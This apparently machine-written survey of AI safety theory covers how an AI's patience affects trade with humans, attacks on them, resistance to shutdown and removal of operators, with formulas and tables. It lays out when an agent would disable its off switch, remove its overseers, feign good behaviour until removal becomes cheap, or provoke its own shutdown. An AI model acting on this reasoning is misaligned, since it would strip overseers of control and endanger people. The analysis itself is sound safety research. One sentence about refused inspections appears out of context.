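Salib and Goldstein state no condition on patience. They leave discounting out of the model and remark in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that cooperation needed more rounds to win. That is true only of a very patient AI. Endless trade at 3 units per round has a present worth of 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds an immediate 5,000 only if

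**γ > 1 − 3/5,000 = 0.9994**

Below this value no number of rounds is enough. An AI with γ = 0.99 values endless trade at 300 units and attacks.

The footnote's omission also matters because of how the model treats past earnings. An attack fixes the attacker's total at 5,000 whatever it has already earned, so an AI that has traded 1,667 times would lose by attacking. A real AI could keep its earnings or would already have spent them, so only future trades can give it a reason not to attack. The condition on γ captures this because it compares future trade with an attack in each round.

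Even a patient AI may attack if it expects its operators to attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their game with trade has two stable outcomes, lasting trade and mutual attack. How much trust the AI needs in order to trade depends on its patience. Suppose it believes that people will trade honestly with probability q and will otherwise attack at once. If endless trade is worth V to the AI, the expected value of trading is qV and that of attacking is 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). The AI trades if V is above 5,000 and q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

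| Discount factor per round | Worth of endless trade | Rounds until trade beats 5,000 | Trust needed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Never | No level is enough |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 | 50% |
| 0.9997 | 10,000 | 2,311 | 17% |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 | 4% |

This is probably the best argument for a patient AI, since the more patient the AI is, the more suspicion the peace can withstand. People can also reduce the suspicion. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to control. People would then be giving up value they could have taken by force, which is better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

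A threshold of 0.9994 is more demanding when trades are less frequent. It corresponds to a half-life of 1,155 rounds, which is a little over three years if the AI makes one trade a day and about 19 hours if it makes one a minute. Making a hundred trades in each round lowers the threshold to 0.94 and the half-life to about 11 rounds. Operators who can't make an AI more patient could therefore get the same effect by trading with it more.

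Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The evidence supports the general mechanism, but it comes from groups of people who need many of the same things and cannot easily manage without other people. An advanced AI might differ in both respects.

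### The odds of winning

So far, an attack on a peaceful opponent has always yielded the full 5,000. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of winning. The paper responds to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that AIs with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. Shulman argues that an AI with poor odds is less dangerous because it is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try.

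The decision depends on the expected utility of cooperation (C), of successful aggression (V) and of failed aggression (F). If aggression succeeds with probability q, the AI attacks when qV + (1 − q)F > C, or

**q > (C − F)/(V − F)**

Discounting affects this comparison only through the three values. Suppose a successful attack is worth 5,000, a failed attack is worth zero, and trade yields 3 units per round. At γ = 0.999, cooperation is worth 3,000, so the AI attacks only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. At γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to 6 percent. An AI too impatient to refuse a certain victory may still refuse a gamble, and the more patient it is, the higher the chance of success it needs before it attacks.

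Shulman proposes ways to bring C closer to V. One is to build AIs whose demands people can satisfy with few resources, an idea that reappears in the 2026 proposal to give an AI the high scores it wants. As with the tungsten cube, an AI that gets nearly everything it wants by cooperating will risk losing it only if it is nearly certain of victory. This is equally true of patient and impatient AIs if the benefits of peace and victory both arrive as steady streams. Modest demands can therefore partly replace patience in the argument for cooperation, but not for an AI whose wants have no limit.

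The other proposal is for people to commit credibly to narrowing the gap between what the AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning. Such a commitment is possible because fighting destroys resources that the two sides could otherwise divide. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. People could end up with much less if the AI is more likely to win. If it has a 90 percent chance of winning, it expects 72 percent and people expect 8, so a peace that left people with only a tenth of the resources would still be better for both sides than war.

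*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that a misaligned AI would not be expected to try to disempower humanity if the costs exceeded the benefits. The paper still concludes that objections to its case for catastrophic risk are probably too weak to make the risk acceptable. Both positions are compatible with Shulman's inequality but differ on the values to put into it. One of those values, the AI's odds of winning, is likely to rise as the AI becomes more capable.

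### When no one can retaliate

The threshold of 0.5 in the repeated game assumes that the operators survive a betrayal and can punish it. An AI that removes them faces no punishment and afterwards gets some payoff w per round on its own. Then w replaces P in the formula, and the AI cooperates if γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − w). With T = 5 and R = 3, the threshold is 0.67 for w = 2 and 0.8 for w = 2.5. Once w reaches 3, the AI defects at any discount factor below 1.

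Salib and Goldstein's best reply is that losing trade can deter an AI that doesn't fear revenge. They argue that even an AI that expected to win would have reason to attack only if victory were worth more to it than continued cooperation. Their argument holds in the formula as long as w stays below R. They add that people could make victory less valuable, for example by preparing a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. People could live without those chips much more easily than an AI could. The system would restore a form of retaliation, but only if the AI could not disable it first.

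An AI's growing power is a harder problem for this case. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a young AI that people could still shut down. The AI offers people a wonderful future in exchange for being allowed to grow. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should refuse, partly because the AI probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake and, once powerful, would have no other reason to keep this one.

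Small contracts avoid this problem at first, because neither side has to trust the other for long. But trade also makes the AI richer, and Salib and Goldstein admit that it could use its wealth to become strong enough to attack safely. People might then face a worse war than the one they had avoided. A patient AI would be more willing to wait for that chance than a short-sighted one.

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI to use its wealth to become more capable of harm. The penalty could depend on how useful the violation was to the AI, since it might not have caused any harm yet. They would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight, or keep their affairs broadly private. These limits are plausible for an AI that still needs the courts, but Salib and Goldstein accept that granting or withholding rights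 would make no difference if an AI could already defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself.

### When people have nothing left to sell

An AI can also lose its reason to cooperate without becoming better at fighting, if people stop being useful to it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to happen. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* they point to chess, where a person working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone, and to medicine, where doctors using an AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does alone. If a superintelligence wanted varied opinions, it could design many different AI minds, which would vary more than people do and use less energy.

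An AI's desire for something people provide would not be enough to protect them either. Farmers want eggs and have no better source than chickens, but they bred the birds to lay faster and often keep them in terrible conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* to argue that an AI would keep people free and healthy only if it cared about them at least a little. Their argument challenges both the case for patience and the suggestion that a need for human praise could control the behavior of a short-sighted AI.

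Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of work. She saves $200 by paying an accountant $300 to do it in an hour. In the same way, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its chips to find primes. Greater capability need not end this arrangement, since it also makes the AI's time on those chips more valuable.

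Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that people could live on the proceeds. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes this point with horses, whose numbers fell after machines took over their work. *AGI will not make labor worthless* concedes this but argues that people are much less replaceable than horses were and can specialise in work that complements what AIs do.

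The principle also does not rule out theft. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's observation that Europeans arriving in America did not necessarily gain more from Native Americans' labour than from their land. *Comparative advantage and AI* similarly comments that people might decide to exterminate mosquitoes even if they could trade with them.

The case depends on whether people's work is worth more to the AI than the resources they use. Suppose a server technician saves the AI 100 units of computing a year and lives on land and energy that the AI could otherwise turn into 60 units. The AI gains 40 units by keeping the technician. If it could turn the same land and energy into 150 units, it would gain 50 by taking them. Salib and Goldstein accept a version of this condition. People can remain useful while the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to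 survive, but an AI short of energy would want the power that keeps them alive. Salib and Goldstein hope that a capable AI would solve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, which would make chips the scarce resource again.

An AI's patience doesn't protect people who take more from it than they contribute. The gain from removing them arrives every year, while the losses from the fight come only once, so an AI that looks further ahead has more reason to fight. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that the longer the future an AI expects, the lower the chance of success at which it would rebel. On this account, trade protects people only if they already have some other guarantee of safety.

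## The case that patience makes an AI resist shutdown

Trade can give a patient AI a reason to leave people alone. But patience also raises the value the AI places on every future step, so it has more to lose if its operators switch it off. This suggests that a patient AI would give up more to stay on, and perhaps to end its operators' control.

### Patience and the shutdown button

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper's Third Theorem shows why patience makes this difficult.

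The theorem describes a course of events by the agent's utility at each step. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that the agent gets 6 units, then 2, and then shuts down because someone has pressed the button. The agent must meet four conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It is indifferent between two courses of events that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
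- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Its preferences are complete, so for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent (one proposed remedy is to train agents that violate this condition).

The agent must also be patient, in a fairly weak sense. Suppose it expects i units of utility at an early step and j at a later one. It is patient in this case if it would give up e early units to gain ke later, and would turn down e extra early units if taking them meant losing le later. The multipliers k and l measure how much later utility the agent demands in exchange for early utility. If the agent discounts exponentially with discount factor γ, both must exceed 1/γⁿ for steps that are n apart, so a more patient agent accepts smaller multipliers.

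The proof compares ⟨i, j⟩ with ⟨i, shutdown⟩, in which someone presses the button before the later step. If the agent prefers to keep running, its preferences form a chain, where ≻ means "is preferred to":

⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ ≻ ⟨i, j⟩ ≻ ⟨i, shutdown⟩

By transitivity, the agent prefers the first course of events to the last, so it would give up e units early to prevent the shutdown and collect the later reward.

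If the agent prefers to shut down, the chain runs the other way:

⟨i, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨i, j⟩ ≻ ⟨i + e, j − le⟩

If the agent prefers shutting down, it would give up e units early to make sure that someone presses the button. If it is indifferent between running and shutting down, it would accept one such trade to ensure the press and another to prevent it. Completeness rules out any other case, so a patient agent will always give up something to cause the press or to prevent it.

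The theorem also implies that a more patient agent would give up more now for the same later gain. To gain 100 units in ten steps, an agent with γ = 0.8 would give up about 11 units now, one with γ = 0.9 about 35, and one with γ = 0.99 about 90.

### Fifty facts for a later hundred and one

Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent that gets one unit of utility for each fact it discovers. To be even modestly useful, the agent should prefer finding 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1. Suppose it is also indifferent to one extra step of running in which it finds nothing. Its preferences are then

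⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ ∼ ⟨50, shutdown⟩

where ∼ means that the agent is indifferent. It follows that the agent would rather find nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 than find 50 facts and shut down at step 2. If it could prevent the shutdown with the time and computing power it would have spent on finding those 50 facts, it would do so.

This requires little patience. An exponential discounter prefers the later 101 facts to the earlier 50 if 101γ > 50, which means γ > 0.495, a half-life of about one step. With γ = 0.9, the agent would give up as many as 90 facts to prevent the shutdown, and with γ = 0.99, as many as 99.

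An agent might also sacrifice utility to cause its own shutdown, though this case is less familiar. Suppose operators burden an agent so heavily that it expects to lose one unit of utility on every future step, while shutdown would bring it zero. With γ = 0.9, the losses from the next step onwards are worth −9 now, so the agent would give up as much as 9 units to avoid them. With γ = 0.99, it would give up as much as 99. Such an agent might misbehave on purpose to make its operators shut it down. Patience therefore increases how much an agent will sacrifice to avoid shutdown or to cause it, depending on whether it expects its future under its operators to be better or worse than being shut down.

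Thornley concludes that the more patient an agent is, the less willing it is to leave the shutdown button alone. More patient agents are also generally more useful, so designers can't simply minimize patience. An agent without even minimal patience would care only about its next action and would seem to an observer to be "flailing wildly".

The theorem establishes how much the agent would be willing to sacrifice to interfere with the button, but not how much it would have to sacrifice. Operators could try to increase the sacrifice required by training the agent to dislike interference. Thornley doubts that this would provide much assurance, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training. It could still mislead people about its behavior, build a decoy button, or persuade another agent to block the real one. The dislike might also be strong enough to prevent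 interference in every training situation but too weak when the agent later has much more to gain. Patience makes both problems worse, since a patient agent will sacrifice more to find a new method or to interfere despite its dislike.

Thornley is cautious about impatient agents. Training with discounted rewards "seems promising", but making an agent less patient also makes it less useful, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice to interfere with shutdown. The approach works only if people can ensure that interfering requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

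### The price of removing the operators

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates such a price for an agent that can end its operators' control permanently. The agent earns one unit of reward per step, and while it tolerates its operators it faces the shutdown risk p. That risk again multiplies its discount factor by 1 − p, so tolerating the operators is worth

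1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

If the agent removes its operators, it pays a cost C and loses the current step's reward. From the next step on, it earns one unit per step with no risk of shutdown, so removal is worth

γ/(1 − γ) − C

When C is zero, removal is worth more if γ/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Multiplying out gives (1 − p)γ² − 2γ + 1 < 0, which holds for discount factors between 0 and 1 if

**γ > (1 − √p)/(1 − p)**

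For a shutdown risk of 1 percent per step, the threshold is about 0.91. The formula becomes simpler in terms of the discount rate ρ. Since 1 − p equals (1 − √p)(1 + √p), the threshold is 1/(1 + √p), and since γ = 1/(1 + ρ), the agent removes its operators if

**ρ < √p**

At a risk of 1 percent, an agent removes its operators if its discount rate is below 10 percent per step. If the operators cut the risk to 0.01 percent, only agents with a rate below 1 percent would remove them. Reducing the risk a hundredfold therefore lowers the threshold discount rate tenfold.

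An agent with γ of 0.5 or less never removes its operators in this model, even if it expects them to switch it off at the next step. To remove them, it would have to give up the current reward, and all its later rewards together are worth no more than that after discounting.

When removal has a cost, the agent goes ahead only if C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this limit is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to be free of a 1 percent risk. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the limit is only 3.74, although the risk is ten times as high. Saklakov gives these examples:

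| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per step | Cost of removal | Net gain from removal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 | +47.8 | Remove |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50 | −1.3 | Tolerate |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3 | +0.74 | Remove |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5 | −1.26 | Tolerate |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | −1.33 | Tolerate |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | −0.33 | Tolerate |

Saklakov describes the agent in the last row as roughly indifferent, but removal would leave it with a quarter less value than it expects under its operators.

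In the paper's model, people who know that the agent would gain by removing them have a reason to switch it off first, so peace is unstable. If they know it would lose by doing so, both sides can safely leave each other alone. Saklakov concludes that designers should align the agent's values with people's, and models an aligned agent as one with an enormous C. Such an agent never removes its operators, but only because the model assumes a value of C high enough to prevent it.

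### If removal can fail

The model assumes that removal always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s, and that after a failed attempt the operators switch the agent off for good. By Shulman's inequality, with failure worth zero, the agent attempts a removal that costs nothing only if

s > [1/(1 − γ(1 − p))] ÷ [γ/(1 − γ)]

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, trying to remove the operators is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 50.25/99, or about 51 percent. If the attempt also reduces the agent's utility by 10 units, the threshold rises to 61 percent. So if operators can defend themselves, an agent might tolerate them for a long time even if it would remove them at once in Saklakov's model.

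This protection weakens quickly as the agent becomes more patient. The next table keeps the shutdown risk at 1 percent and the cost at zero.

| Discount factor | Worth of tolerating | Worth of successful removal | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | No chance is high enough |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 19 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 99.0 | 9,999 | 1% |

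Patience had the opposite effect in the earlier example based on Shulman's inequality because victory was worth a fixed amount. In Saklakov's model, as the agent becomes more patient, the value of freedom grows without limit, but the risk of shutdown keeps the value of tolerating the operators below 100 units.

### If the agent can change the risk

Saklakov also keeps the shutdown probability p fixed whatever the agent does, although operators would probably trust an agent more after a long period of good behavior. Suppose p is 1 percent on each of the first ten steps and 0.01 percent on each step after that. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the first ten steps are worth about 9.2 units and the later ones about 81, so tolerating the operators is worth about 90 units, compared with 50 if p stays at 1 percent. The most the agent would give up to remove them falls from 48.75 units to about 9.

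If the operators instead become alarmed and the risk of shutdown rises from 1 percent to 10 percent per step, the same agent would give up almost 90 units to remove them. Threatening shutdown more often therefore makes this agent more dangerous unless the operators also make themselves harder to remove.

An agent that wants to lower its shutdown risk has options besides force. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that it could comply with its operators, make itself indispensable or influence their decisions, and that it would choose by comparing what it would have to give up for each. An agent that chose influence could leave its operators formally in charge while making sure they never shut it down. Saklakov's model leaves out these alternatives, along with anything useful the operators might provide, so it probably overstates how often a patient agent would choose outright removal.

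If the cost of removing the operators falls over time, the model can be too optimistic instead. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if the agent gained by waiting. In the second row of the table of examples, the agent tolerates its operators because removing them would cost 50 units. Suppose it expects to become more capable, so that removal will cost only 10 units in twenty steps' time. Its best plan is to obey for twenty steps and then remove them. During those steps, its operators would see the same good behavior as if it planned to obey throughout. Waiting and then removing them is worth about 76 units, compared with 50 for obeying throughout and 49 for removing them at once.

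### How many goals favor survival

Saklakov also makes the much broader claim that for "almost all reward functions" an agent without special concern for people will avoid or prevent shutdown. The exceptions are supposed to be pathological goals that favor being off. Yet the agents in four of the six rows above have an ordinary goal and still tolerate the risk of shutdown.

Saklakov cites Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) for support, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves something weaker. Its environments have a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. Shuffling a reward function reassigns the same numbers to different states. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favor an action, they mean that for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favor that action as favor the alternative. The result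 also requires certain symmetries in the environment. Roughly, the states the agent can reach by one action must include a copy of those it can reach by the other.

A simple example shows how patience can make an agent avoid shutdown. An agent can shut down permanently, or it can enter a corridor that leads to 1,000 rooms and stay in any one of them. Every state, including shutdown, has a different reward. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next step, so it compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing in the corridor. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, exactly half of the arrangements favor shutdown. In the limiting case γ = 1, the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so it ignores the corridor's reward and chooses the best place to stay, which is shutdown in only one of every 1,001 arrangements.

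Turner and colleagues prove that perfectly patient agents tend to avoid shutdown in a wide range of environments. Some of their results hold at every discount factor, but these require symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises the general guarantee from at least half to at least three quarters in a toy example, and shows that more symmetries make the tendency stronger.

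### Thorstad's objections

Counting reward functions predicts behavior only if the count resembles the way AIs get their goals. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) objects that designers choose rewards deliberately. It gives the example of someone who meets an old lady and could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these actions would rank something other than helping highest, but this gives no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

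Thorstad also shows how much the theorem depends on representing shutdown as a single state. Designers could replace that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 10,000 states and the corridor still leads to 1,000 rooms, a perfectly patient agent enters Dreamland under about 91 percent of the shuffled reward functions. A capable agent might recognize that the 10,000 states are much the same and value them alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. If the agent does enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless. Either way, the theorem gives less reason to fear a lasting threat.

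Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the step from incentives to catastrophe. Power may help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents with those goals will pursue it, or pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor. They regard the strength of the argument as an open question.

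### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects, that an AI's desires are random. Gallow proves that the AI is then equally likely to prefer either action in any choice between two. With three or more actions, or a series of choices, some biases appear. The AI is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

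This differs from Turner and colleagues' result partly because Gallow's agents can care about how an outcome comes about. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of π might also prefer not to interrupt its calculations to take over the world. Impatience can also be part of the goal itself. If an AI wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would only delay the delivery.

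Gallow replies to critics that two opposing biases affect whether an AI keeps more choices open, so the apparent bias towards power may not hold. An early action that leads to more choices is part of more of the AI's possible plans, which makes the action more likely. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. Gallow has no general answer as to which bias is stronger.

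### Replies to the critics

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea without assuming that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney concludes that power is, in a precise sense, useful for most goals, but that this often predicts little, because an agent's options may be impossible to rank by power without knowing its goals. For example, whether a chemistry laboratory or a printing press gives an agent more power depends on whether it wants to develop medicines or spread ideas. The prediction becomes stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, since that would serve nearly any goal. Tarsney's defense therefore matters most for an AI that could realistically expect to win a conflict with its operators.

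Clark replies to Gallow with an argument that does not depend on randomly chosen goals. If a goal requires the agent to keep running for some time, shutdown before then makes success less likely, whatever proportion of other possible goals would favor survival. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid shutdown, but the argument does not establish how strong that incentive is. Clark also limits the argument to agents that regard their goal as settled and see no value in correction. An agent that thought its operators might be right to stop it could prefer to let them.

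Thornley's theorem doesn't depend on counting goals either, so the objections to random rewards don't apply to it. Thorstad's point about people who won't rob banks is more relevant, because an AI might care about its operators as well as its main goal. In Saklakov's model, that concern lowers the net gain from removing them. At a shutdown risk of 1 percent per step, a concern worth 50 steps of reward is just enough to restrain an agent with γ = 0.99. The concern would have to be worth more than 908 steps for γ = 0.999, and 9,900 for γ = 0.9999.

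## The case for adjusting something other than the discount rate

A very patient agent would need enormous concern for its operators before it stopped wanting to remove them. Designers could lower γ instead, but some critics think a preference for earlier rewards doesn't belong in an AI's values at all. They would let the AI care about the distant future, so its tolerance of operators would have to come from something other than short-sightedness.

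### Does discounting belong in an AI's values?

One argument against built-in discounting is moral. Someone who discounts other people's welfare by 5 percent a year thinks that clean water for a poor family matters 5 percent more this year than next year, and critics regard this as plain discrimination. The discount compounds to a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006, after a century, so preventing the torture of one person today would justify the torture of 168 people a hundred years later. The weights also rise for earlier dates, so one person in 1600 counts as much as 1.2 billion people in 2008.

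An AI with such values might spend everything it had on a tiny chance of time travel, because it would give the past so much weight. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an AI that doesn't discount can also face a tiny chance of a nearly unlimited prize, such as escaping the eventual death of the universe.

The critics also make a practical argument. Much discounting comes from poor foresight, the risk of not surviving and limited influence over later events, all of which change with circumstances. An AI that learns to forecast better, or that faces fewer dangers, should give the future more weight. If its designers have written an average of these factors into its utility function, it will try to keep that average as it improves itself, even after the reasons for it no longer apply.

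A problem with building γ = 0.855 into the agent is that it still refuses the ten inspections after its operators promise not to switch it off.

The reply is that an agent may care less about later events. This preference doesn't depend on a forecast, so better forecasts can't show that the preference is mistaken. The critics concede that an agent can have any utility function without having to justify it, but they warn that an agent that cares less about later events sacrifices the future for the present, and that cooperation breaks down when the parties care too little about later rounds.

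This concession helps designers who want a low γ as a safety measure, since they are not making a forecast either. But designers who leave discounting out of the utility function should expect a capable agent to act as if γ were close to 1, so whatever makes it tolerant of human operators has to work when the agent is that patient.

### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent might tolerate correction because it isn't sure what it should be doing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

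Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70 percent chance of being worth 4 units to the human and a 30 percent chance of being worth −6. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. If the human knows which case is true and always decides correctly, the bad action never happens, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The robot gains 1.8 units by leaving its off switch alone, which is the expected loss the human prevents.

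Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its action would be good or bad. This holds even if the robot doesn't value obedience, because the human's decision gives it useful information about its own goal.

The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. Let the human choose wrongly with probability e in either case. Waiting is then worth 2.8 − 4.6e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 39 percent. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it can accept:

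| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Worth of acting at once | Worth of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot bypasses the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to defer to a human who might be wrong. Sometimes people want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the child switch it off.

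People don't usually err at a constant rate, however, and they tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such a person as allowing an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 2, the human wrongly blocks the good action 12 percent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 5 percent of the time. At 70 percent confidence, waiting is still worth 2.38.

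If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how much the chance of permission rises with each unit of U, E[π′] is its expected value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human pressed the switch at random. The robot waits if the human's decisions track U closely enough, relative to the robot's uncertainty, to make up for that loss.

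*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Carey and Everitt (2023) also note in *Human Control* that an agent with inaccurate starting beliefs about people's values may ignore their instructions, so correction can fail just when the agent is badly wrong.

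A request to stop may still influence a fairly confident agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares such an agent to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. For an AI, an urgent request is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. The request can only influence the AI in this way if the AI cares about what people want, or at least about the disaster they are warning it of.

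The off-switch game has only one round and no discount factor, but simple additions can show the effect of patience. Patience helps if the human takes one step to answer, because waiting for a perfect human is then worth 2.8γ, and the robot waits if γ is above 0.36.

Patience does the opposite if the robot has another way to find out what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. Suppose this takes ten steps longer than asking but gives the right answer every time, while the human errs 10 percent of the time. Asking is worth 2.34, and investigating alone is worth 2.8γ^10. The robot asks at γ = 0.9, but above about 0.982 it disables the switch. As γ approaches 1, uncertainty about the goal protects the operators only if their judgment is at least as good as anything the robot could eventually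 learn without them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open how the game changes over many rounds.

### Expecting correction to help

An agent can be sure of its goal and still doubt that it will pursue the goal without mistakes. Clark uses this distinction to explain when human override lowers or raises a goal's value to an agent.

An agent with a settled goal, in Clark's sense, does not expect people to teach it anything about the goal or catch its errors, so it treats intervention as pure interference. If people override the agent on a task with probability v, and each override reduces the value it achieves by L units on average, its expected loss is vL. With a 10 percent chance of an override that loses 20 units, the expected loss is 2 units per task.

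Oversight can become a net benefit to the agent if it expects to make errors. Suppose it expects to make a serious error in one task out of ten, and each uncaught error loses it 60 units. If it expects its overseers to catch nine out of ten of these errors, their corrections are worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 60 = 5.4 units per task. The agent still loses 2 units per task to needless overrides, but oversight leaves it 3.4 units better off, so it wants to keep its overseers even though it has no doubt about its goal.

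Clark notes that this benefit shrinks as the agent becomes more competent. In the example, oversight stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 3.7 percent. An agent that wrongly believed it had reached that point would also want to end oversight, and doing so would harm its own goal.

Clark's account has no time steps, so it doesn't say how patience affects the result. Suppose the agent does one task per step and its error rate falls by a twentieth of its current value each time. Permanent oversight is then worth

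5.4/(1 − 0.95γ) − 2/(1 − γ)

This is positive only for γ below about 0.971. At γ = 0.9, permanent oversight is worth about +17 units, while at γ = 0.99 it is worth about −109. The patient agent gives more weight to the many later steps when it expects to need little help.

Either agent would do best to accept correction for the first twenty steps and then try to end it. At that point, the agent with γ = 0.9 would give up about 7 units to be free of its overseers, and the agent with γ = 0.99 would give up about 167. As γ approaches 1, an agent that expects correction will reliably tolerate its overseers only if correction still helps it more than it hinders it. That could happen if the agent's tasks became harder or more dangerous as its skill grew, or if overseers made fewer needless overrides.

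### No preference about when to shut down

Designers could also try to make the agent indifferent to when it shuts down. An older method, utility indifference, gives the agent a compensating reward when people tell it to shut down, which removes its reason to influence whether they do. Carey and Everitt point out that such an agent has no reason to protect equipment it needs only for shutting down, or to avoid building other agents that resist shutdown.

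The compensation for shutdown must also equal the reward the agent gives up, which is larger for a more patient agent. An agent that earns one unit per step expects a discounted total of 10 units at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. If the compensation is 1 percent too low, the agent would sacrifice up to 0.1 units to prevent shutdown at γ = 0.9 and up to 10 at γ = 0.999.

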